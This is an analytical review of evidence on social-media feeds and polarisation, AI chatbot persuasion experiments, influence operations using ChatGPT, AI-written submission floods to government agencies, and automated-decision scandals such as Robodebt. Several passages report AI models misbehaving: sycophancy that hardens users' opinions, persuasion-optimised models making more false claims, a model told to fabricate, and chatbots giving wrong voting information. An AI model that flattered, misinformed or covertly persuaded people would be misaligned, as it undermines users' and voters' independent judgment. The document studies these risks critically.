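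If this is right, the Facebook experiments provide little evidence about whether feeds shaped people's politics in the first place. Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm for people who had probably used it for years, and whose choice of friends and pages it had already influenced. But the evidence from X is more limited than the size of the study suggests. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, so the results for switching the algorithm on come from about 1,200 people, and the data on which accounts they followed come from fewer than 600. These users had chosen to avoid the algorithm and may have reacted to it differently from others. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the effect.

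### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed more selectively. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that re-ranked the posts in their feeds in real time. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down for some people and inserted more of them for others.

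In a study published in *Science* in 2025, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both results were only just statistically significant, and the warming could plausibly have been anything from 0.2 to 4 degrees. The two effects were about the same size even though one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other only 23% more. The study is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its exact size.

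Stray and colleagues then ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They invited other researchers to propose ranking systems, had judges assess the entries, and tested three of the entries along with two systems of their own. One system promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity, and another also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from 95 credible outlets. The other two selected posts that would appeal to both parties or that contradicted stereotypes about them. A browser extension applied the rankings, and the final sample was 9,386 people.

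Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but a little more on X, so a company would not necessarily lose its audience by making its feed less divisive.

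Stray and colleagues point out that American affective polarisation has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so their result equals about two and a half years of increase. The comparison is correct but flattering, because they measured a small change while the extension was running, and nobody knows how much of it would remain once the extension was gone. On the other hand, the effect might have been larger if the extension had worked on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, politicians and other popular accounts would also have a reason to post differently, which no experiment on scattered individuals can capture.

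### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on feelings towards the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook or no Instagram | 6 weeks | Close to zero |
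| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on or off on X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 1 week | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The results conflict less than the headlines about them suggest. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they would have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found. The treatments also had different aims. Both experiments that found a change in hostility chose posts by their tone or content. A chronological feed has several effects at once, and some may cancel out. For example, it reduces incivility but adds untrustworthy news.

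Most of the experiments changed one platform and nothing else in a person's life. Iyer reports that when Guess and colleagues made Facebook and Instagram duller, people spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube. Their friends still had ranked feeds and went on sharing what they found there. Such an experiment estimates the effect of changing one person's feed in a society full of ranked feeds. Critics of social media usually want to know what would happen if everyone's feed changed, which an experiment lasting a few months in one country can't show.

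Who controls access to the platform also matters. Under the terms of the 2020 project, Meta could not block results, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis. But Meta was closely involved in choosing the research questions, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* acknowledges that the company paid the research costs. Wagner called the studies rigorous but concluded that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Researchers who use browser extensions avoid this problem, but they have smaller samples, can't collect data from phones, and get no warning when the platform changes its algorithm during a study.

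The evidence so far suggests that feeds can make people slightly more hostile and can shift new users' views on current issues. It gives little support to the idea that ranking algorithms are the main cause of American polarisation. It can't exclude a larger effect that built up over a decade, because nearly everyone had already been exposed to these algorithms by the time researchers got access.

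### What "81% higher odds" means

A feed chooses from what other people have written, whereas a chatbot can write an argument for one reader and answer their objections. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of the human and GPT-4 opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than people who debated a human who didn't have them.

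The 81.2% increase is in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If GPT-4 and a person are equally persuasive, each has an even chance of doing better, or odds of 1. Odds 81.2% higher are 1.812, which corresponds to a chance of 64.4%. So when one debater did better than the other, it was GPT-4 about 64 times in 100 instead of 50. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 81% more minds, or 81% of minds.

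The same increase in odds adds more percentage points of agreement when an audience is evenly split than when few people agree. It raises agreement to 64.4% if half of the audience would have agreed anyway, but only to 8.7% if 5% would have. These figures measure agreement, which participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than votes. Someone who moved from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" had moved towards the chatbot's position but still disagreed with it.

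### Larger experiments on issues and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study. The team included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and the political scientist Helen Margetts. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

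The average treatment moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by 11.8. GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message. When the researchers asked again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, even though the chats had lasted only nine minutes.

These figures are points on a scale of agreement, though Hackenburg and colleagues call them percentage points. An average gain of 9 could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 49 and still leaned against the proposal. It could also mean that 9 people in 100 went from total opposition to total support. The average is the same in both cases, but the second would matter far more in a referendum.

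Chatbots change people's views of candidates less than their views of issues, at least in America. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in three countries. In the United States, where 2,306 people took part before the 2024 election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people who had favoured the other side by about 10 points. American voters probably moved less because they knew more about their candidates or had firmer loyalties.

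Estimating the effect of such conversations on an election requires assumptions about how many people take part. Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to have such a conversation, and each conversation raises a person's chance of voting for its candidate by 4 percentage points. The candidate's share of the vote then rises by 0.2 points. If the election is a month away and 40% of the effect lasts, the gain is 0.08 points, or 800 votes per million. This would change very few results, though George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The estimate also assumes that the other side does nothing.

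The models in these experiments are old by now. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. Its first experiment compared AI with ordinary survey participants, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. This settles whether AI can out-persuade experts, but most voters are busy and, unlike the judges champion debaters are used to, don't have to listen to the end.

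### Personal data, facts and falsehoods

Many people fear that chatbots will use personal data to find each voter's weaknesses. Salvi and colleagues' result seemed to support this, because GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people when it lacked personal facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the argument, including training a model on participants' attitudes and demographics. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. Their estimate deserves more weight because their study was more than eighty times as large as Salvi's and compared personalised with unpersonalised AI directly. A campaign might still do better with years of someone's private messages than with a short questionnaire.

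Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size and released months apart, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at a few large companies will therefore not stop a determined campaign.

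The most effective instruction was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. Techniques from psychology, such as framing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims generally shifted opinions more. However, the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about those conversations, such as their apparent authority, may explain part of the effect.

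When the AI models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Another AI model, whose judgments largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims across the whole study as accurate. The accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

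The evidence suggests that the falsehoods are not what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of a model producing claims faster than it can get them right. Making chatbots accurate may therefore reduce their persuasive power only slightly, which is good news for anyone who wants honest chatbots but less comforting for democracy. A company that eliminated every false claim could still have a product that moves millions of people towards one side of an argument by presenting selected true facts.

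### Chatbots and influence campaigns outside the laboratory

In all these experiments the researchers recruited the participants, and in the large ones they told the model which side to argue. Ordinary users choose when to consult a chatbot, and it usually has no instructions to persuade them. Inaccurate information may be the immediate danger for those who ask about an election.

A nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions about how to vote. In October 2026, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date, McQue reports. Claude got about one in three wrong, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged 7% or 8%. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said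 it got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

An overall error rate of 14% doesn't mean that 14% of users were misled, since some chatbots have far more users than others, and many users will have checked elsewhere. But a wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their opinions. None of the persuasion experiments would detect that, and such errors are also much easier to fix.

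Deliberate campaigns are harder to observe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. OpenAI gave a rare inside view in October 2026, when it banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations. The Record described the operations in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven journalists they had invented. They also posted AI-written comments on social media,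 but few people seem to have noticed them.

The parts that worked best relied on old methods, such as a respectable front and a byline. AI made the forgeries and articles cheaper to produce, but the operators still needed someone with an audience to pass them on. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, deceptive networks on Facebook reached at least 37 million American users, according to a study listed in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study*. Three of the 49 networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, and here too, unconnected accounts that reshared their posts played an important part.

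Neither source establishes that anyone changed their vote. OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT, but not how they use models they have downloaded. Most of the 37 million people reached may have scrolled past. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* points out that political misinformation is a tiny part of what circulates on social media, and George and Klaus report that AI did less damage to the 2024 elections than many had feared. A Romanian court's annulment of a presidential vote that year is a reason not to be complacent, though nobody has measured how many votes the Russian operation changed there.

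### Capability, exposure and effect

AI safety researchers tend to prefer laboratory tests, which measure a model's capability to influence someone who agrees to listen. Google DeepMind's company framework relies on such tests. They can give warning before a release and are good for finding causes, such as the effect of one instruction or training method. But they reproduce little of real politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt whether people would sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

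Political scientists prefer field studies, which measure what people actually saw and whether it affected them. But these studies can only examine systems as companies and campaigns use them at the time. A study of Facebook in 2020 could not have shown what effect the platform would have if its owner tried to swing an election. Similarly, a finding that few voters encountered a persuasive chatbot in 2024 is a poor guide to 2028.

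Both methods would miss some possible effects. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues worry in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that sycophantic chatbots harden the opinions their users already hold. A persuasion experiment tests whether people move towards a new position, so it would miss people who kept their position and became more certain of it. The researchers also worry that many people will come to rely on similar models and express a narrower range of ideas. No single conversation would reveal that, so they want AI safety to add system-level tests to its benchmarks.

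To combine the strengths of both methods, researchers could randomly vary how a popular chatbot answers political questions for its ordinary users, with their consent, and follow those users through an election. They could measure who asks political questions, what the chatbot tells them, what they believe a month later and whether they vote. Only chatbot companies can run such an experiment at full scale. The Meta project suggests that outside researchers should first agree with the company on terms such as who chooses the research questions and who must tell them if the product changes during the study.

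## How AI changes the work and accountability of public institutions

Between elections, people mostly meet their government in offices that grant benefits, collect taxes and write regulations. AI could damage the way these offices work without changing a single vote. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, most of them AI researchers, analyse this danger in their working draft of March 2026. They borrow a model of government from the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch, who in the 1960s described institutions as systems that process information. The model is a loop with three stages:

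1. Input: citizens tell institutions what they want by voting, protesting, suing, commenting on proposed rules or applying for help.
2. Processing: legislatures, courts and agencies sort these demands and make decisions.
3. Feedback: institutions announce their decisions and give reasons, so that people can accept them, appeal, or vote differently next time.

The links between the stages matter as much as the stages themselves. For example, an agency could accept every complaint and publish every decision without any complaint ever affecting a decision.

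### Seven threats and what alignment can do about them

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways in which AI could break the loop, and sort them by their relation to alignment.

| Threat | What goes wrong | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who rely on a few similar models come to frame issues in the same way | Alignment methods cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Chatbots that please their users harden the users' opinions | Alignment methods cause it |
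| Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more AI-written submissions than they can read | Persists with perfect alignment |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs less to produce than to check | Persists with perfect alignment |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an institution reached a decision | Better alignment could reduce it |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy AI take on its developer's values | Alignment methods cause it |
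| Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens and more on AI providers | Persists with perfect alignment |

The threats that persist even when models are aligned come from AI's low cost and large scale. If a lobbying group asks for 3,000 polite, accurate letters to a regulator, a perfectly aligned model will write them, and the regulator will have to read them all. Other threats come from the training that makes models safe and helpful. Training on people's approval rewards flattery and discourages unusual ideas, and the written principles used to train a model bring its developer's values into every office that uses it. Better alignment could make decisions easier to audit if it produced models whose stated reasons matched their real ones.

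The sorting is useful, but less clear-cut than it looks. A chatbot that flatters its users is badly aligned by most definitions, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect that training models to be less sycophantic would help. Developers could also limit how many letters a model writes for one campaign, which would reduce congestion a little, although anyone with a downloaded model could ignore the limit.

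### When an agency gets more comments than it can read

A US agency that wants to make a regulation normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone, and answer the significant ones. The effort of writing a comment has usually kept the number within what staff can handle, but AI removes most of that effort.

Suppose an agency can read 400 comments a day and receives 300, all genuine. Then 3,700 AI-generated comments arrive as well. If the staff pick 400 of the 4,000 at random, they will read only about 30 of the genuine ones. So the agency installs a filter that keeps 95% of genuine comments and 5% of AI-generated ones.

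| | Arrive each day | Pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 300 | 285 |
| Synthetic | 3,700 | 185 |
| Total | 4,000 | 470 |

Even with the filter, the agency receives 70 more comments a day than it can handle. The filter stops 95% of synthetic comments, but so many arrive that they still make up about 39% of the comments that pass. It also blocks comments from 15 citizens a day, who may never find out.

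The filter is still much better than none, since a random 400 of the 470 comments would include about 243 genuine ones. The agency could also make it stricter. If it kept 85% of genuine comments and 2% of synthetic ones, 329 would pass and the staff could read them all. These would include 255 genuine comments, slightly more than before, but the filter would reject comments from 45 citizens instead of 15. Choosing between these settings means deciding whether it is worse to reject a citizen's comment or to leave it unread, and an engineer has no special authority to decide that. If the sender then doubled the number of synthetic comments, at almost no cost, 403 comments would pass the stricter filter and the agency would be over capacity again.

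These numbers are invented, and the example treats every comment as either genuine or synthetic, whereas many people now write with AI's help. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that AI help causes problems even if an agency verifies every commenter's identity. Officials tend to read a long, well-argued comment as a sign that its author cares about the subject and understands it. Once anyone can produce such a comment in a minute, officials may misjudge what the public wants.

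The example also assumes that staff must read comments one by one. Marcum and Paine, who have answered public comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive and is more concerned with the substance of the arguments. If 3,700 synthetic comments repeat 20 arguments, software can group them and staff can answer those 20 arguments. The Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, many from mass campaigns, and still finished its work. A large number of comments would be much harder to deal with if each made a different argument or cited a different false claim.

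Public comments do affect regulations, so a flood of them could do real damage. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on the work of 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to match them with agencies' replies and final rules. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. They took wording directly from about 11% of comments about provisions they later modified, and from 26% of comments about newly added provisions. About 30% of comments had technical content, which is evidence against the common belief that worthless comments swamp the process. But the researchers did not separate comments written with AI from the rest, so their data cannot show whether AI has made matters worse.

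### What the surges have done so far

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for surges that strained a public service and that officials or reputable sources blamed on AI. Starting from 2,288 candidate services, they found 84 such surges in 11 countries. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of the 84 surges, the cause was easily produced, legally fluent text, which people generally submitted themselves. The researchers did not yet see evidence of AI agents filing claims on their own.

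Schmitz and colleagues warn that they cannot tell from their data how much of any surge AI caused. Demand for some of these services began rising before ChatGPT existed, and an overworked official may blame AI for an increase with several causes. But the search would also have missed any surge that nobody publicly attributed to AI. They judge the effects so far as moderate, and milder than the strain from some earlier mass comment campaigns.

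A vote in Southern California shows how hard it is to prove that a flood of comments changed a decision. In June 2025, the region's air pollution authority considered fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, which it estimated would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. More than 20,000 opposing messages arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, and the board rejected the proposal 7 to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation whose evidence is weaker than that headline implies. The authority asked a small sample of senders whether they had written, but only five answered, and three said they knew nothing about the messages. It is unclear what CiviClick used AI for, and the board was also under other pressure, including a federal prosecutor's threat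 of a legal challenge. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers called for an investigation. If someone did send messages in other people's names, the offence would be impersonation, whether or not they used AI.

Some reported floods of AI-assisted submissions are smaller than they sound. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) describes a go-kart track in Sydney whose supporters used AI to help them send the city council 3,682 submissions about a planning application. The previous record was 800. The submissions averaged 94 words and totalled 345,000, which the operator boasted would take staff 45 days to read. At 200 words a minute, one person could read them in about 29 hours, or four working days. Recording and assessing them would take longer, but 45 days seems far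 too high.

Official counts of public comments can also mislead. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that anyone who attached a file to a comment on the US government's Regulations.gov site could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public total. Their test raised one count from 310 to over a million. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question about how many people a commenter represented in September 2026.

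Governments responded to the surge in 56% of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, usually on a small scale. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made submission harder in 14 and redesigned part of the service in 13. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on energy policy. Fees and similar obstacles work quickly, but they deter poor people and those who struggle with computers more than they deter a well-funded campaign. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear such obstacles more than the surge itself, and governments have begun to impose them, though only in a minority of known cases.

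### Decisions that nobody can check

Congestion affects what citizens can tell an institution. Unauditable authority affects what they can find out from it. People can only contest a decision if someone can establish how the institution reached it, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think AI makes this difficult for three reasons that reinforce each other:

- A model can explain its decision, but nobody can reliably confirm that the explanation describes what the model actually did. A court can cross-examine an official under oath.
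- A caseworker makes hundreds of decisions and a model can make millions, far too many for appeals and audits designed for human caseworkers.
- Trade secrets, contracts and privacy law can keep auditors away from the model and its training data.

Two official inquiries, in Australia and the Netherlands, documented what happens when citizens cannot contest decisions that software helped to make, even when the software is not advanced AI.

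#### Robodebt

The Australian government introduced Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

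Suppose a waiter earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the second half. Averaging the income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the waiter seems to have hidden A$13,000. The system would then issue a demand for repayment unless the waiter could show that the system was wrong.

Responding to the Robodebt letters was hard. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the letters did not explain how or why a debt had arisen, and for some periods they gave no phone number. The department told people to find old payslips and bank statements and submit them online.

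The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it continued for three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that inquiries by several oversight agencies did not stop it, nor did the many individual appeals in which a tribunal rejected income averaging. Each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it, and the department kept sending letters to everyone else. Officials also ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal. The Federal Court did not rule against it until 2019,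 and an A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020.

In 2022, a new government began the full inquiry, a Royal Commission, that it had promised during the election campaign. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". So an election eventually repaired some of the harm that the tribunal and the oversight agencies had failed to stop, but only after most of it had happened.

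#### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. It used a statistical model to help choose which claims its staff should check, and a non-Dutch nationality could raise a claim's risk score. The way officials read the law also contributed to the harm. They believed it did not allow a smaller penalty, so they often demanded the whole year's benefit back over even a small mistake. Many families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

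The parliamentary inquiry delivered its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020 (Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, *Parlementaire ondervraging Kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2020). According to a summary by Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the report concluded that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority had all failed. These failures largely explain why correction came so late. Politicians had demanded a hard line on fraud, and the highest administrative court upheld the harsh reading of the law until 2019, so parents who appealed were seeking help from institutions that had already accepted that reading.

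The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government offered victims a flat sum in compensation. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024, and a speech at its presentation described checks and balances that did not work and warnings that nobody acted on (Tweede Kamer, 2024). *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025) describes the continuing effects on affected parents' children who had been placed outside the home.

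#### What the two cases suggest about AI

Robodebt used arithmetic that a schoolchild could check, but several hundred thousand people could not effectively challenge it because they lacked an explanation, a phone number and an official with the power to stop the scheme. Research that makes AI models easier to understand would not have supplied any of these. The two affairs therefore support the institutional part of the argument and show that unexplained decisions can do great harm even without a complex model.

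They also raise doubts about a popular remedy, keeping a human in charge. The Royal Commission found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But in the Netherlands, officials handled the files and still enforced the rule. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of six government AI systems in countries from the United States to China, similarly finds that human oversight can fail when a system's users do not follow the procedures.

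Advanced AI could make it harder to investigate government decisions afterwards. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and could ask officials why they had chosen income averaging. An inquiry into a language model's decisions could still question the officials who bought the model, but perhaps nobody could explain why it had rejected a particular claim. Courts offer some protection, because US agencies must explain their rules. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports former officials' warning that judges may overturn rules agencies wrote with AI. That protection depends on somebody knowing that AI was involved and being able to afford a lawsuit.

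Often nobody outside the government knows which algorithms it uses. British departments should list theirs on a public website, but the site had only 125 records at the time of a recent parliamentary report, up from 33 at an earlier count. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*, the responsible ministry admitted that the list was incomplete. Australia's government promised to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that such reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the deeper reasons governments build these systems.

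### Values that come with the software

Robodebt carried out a policy the government had chosen. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about a different case, in which a government that buys a model also gets some of its developer's choices. Most countries cannot train their own frontier model. The companies that train these models write a constitution or specification covering what the model may discuss, which requests it should refuse and how it should handle contested questions.

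Suppose two countries' welfare offices use chatbots from different developers. One developer's rules encourage the model to tell claimants how to appeal, while the other's call for caution about legal advice, so that model suggests asking a lawyer. More people will probably appeal in the first country, although neither parliament voted on this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast this kind of influence with older forms of dependence, such as reliance on the SWIFT network for payments between banks. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows that someone is putting pressure on it, but a government may never notice a model's defaults, because the model is working as its developer intended.

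Governments can change many of these defaults by giving a model their own instructions, training it further, or running an open model on their own computers. But an office without technical staff will probably accept what the supplier offers, and officials usually negotiate the contract in private. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want governments to use several suppliers and make it easy to switch between them.

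A developer's restrictions also have some merit. If an agency asked a model to compile a list of critical journalists, most supporters of democracy would be glad if it refused. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that people will disagree about which side is right in such a case, but they object that nobody has authorised a company to settle the disagreement.

This threat has the least evidence of the three. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not describe any government decision that came out differently because of a model's constitution. Spangher and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about defaults. They asked language models to comment on 558 proposed US regulations and compared their comments with ones people had written. Outright opposition to a proposal made up 5.1% of GPT-5 mini's claims and 30.4% of human claims. When models and people addressed the same point, most models'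 claims agreed least often with those of labour unions. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims.

GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38%, a gap of 30 points. An agency that used such a model to predict objections would expect too little opposition and learn too little about accidents at work. This bias probably comes from the text the models learned from, and could have arisen without anyone at the companies choosing it. It may be shrinking, since the gap between the most and least favoured groups was 7 points for the more capable GPT-5.

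### The case for AI in government

A chatbot could have helped many of Robodebt's victims by explaining income averaging, spotting the error and drafting an appeal, all for free. Researchers in public administration call the effort of dealing with government "administrative burden". It includes learning what one is entitled to, filling in the forms, and putting up with the stress. Schmitz and colleagues explain how AI could reduce all three, and note that some governments deliberately keep the burden high so that fewer people claim.

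Demand often rises when contact becomes easier. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. That means more work for the city, but it may also mean that more potholes get fixed. The German court cases can be read the same way. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win, but if courts uphold the same share of a larger number of claims, more people receive benefits that an office wrongly refused them, including some who would previously have given up.

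Optimists expect still more from AI inside government. *The Agentic State* (2025), a white paper on AI agents in public administration, predicts that agents will tailor services to each citizen, handle routine cases and leave only difficult ones to officials, so that "bureaucracy melts away". This forecast has no precedent. Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, are more cautious. They list benefits such as efficiency, easier access and better-informed policy, but make each depend on safeguards like transparency and human oversight, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their framework empirically.

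Greater state capacity can also make a bad policy worse. Robodebt increased the Australian state's capacity to issue debts, and its speed was part of the harm. The optimists' case is therefore stronger for uses that help citizens understand rules, claim benefits and appeal decisions than for uses that help officials refuse claims or recover money.

Scully and Henderson, whose organisation promotes tools for public participation, want governments to spend money on reading more submissions instead of discouraging them. This seems right for benefits and appeals, where each case involves a person with something at stake. It is less clearly right for comments on regulations, where agencies need good arguments more than large numbers of letters.

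### How much anyone has measured

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say all seven threats are already visible to some degree. They collected no new data, and the evidence they cite is uneven. Experiments have measured how chatbots affect beliefs, but over weeks rather than years. Some other examples involve no modern AI. After the 2020 election, for instance, activists sent so many records requests to election offices in places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, that staff had to neglect other work.

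On congestion, researchers have measured the volume of submissions, but not how much of the increase is due to AI or how many genuine comments officials now miss. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a related position paper, goes beyond the evidence when it warns of agencies "flooded" with "paralyzing volumes of input". On unauditable authority, the inquiries provide thousands of pages of evidence about simpler software, from which it is reasonable to infer that advanced AI will be worse. The argument about procurement rests mostly on an analogy with payment networks, and the argument about power concentration mostly on an analogy with oil-rich states.

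Institutions adapted to the printing press, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that they may have only years to adapt this time, rather than decades. The cases suggest that institutions respond faster when the burden falls on officials than when it falls on citizens. Officials have responded to floods of comments within months, whereas Robodebt, which burdened citizens and brought in money, took about four years to end. If this pattern is general, decisions that cannot be audited deserve more concern than floods of comments, which get more attention.

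### Testing institutions as well as models

Tests of a single model would miss most of these problems. Each of the 3,700 synthetic comments in the example could pass any test for accuracy and politeness. System-level evaluation would instead measure how long citizens wait on the agency, how many genuine arguments reach its decision-makers, and whose comments get lost.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose starting with simulations, in which AI agents play the public and send growing numbers of submissions to a simulated agency. Simulations take few resources, but simulated citizens share the biases of the models behind them. Spangher and colleagues' models wrote comments that rarely opposed anything, which suggests that a simulated public could be far too agreeable.

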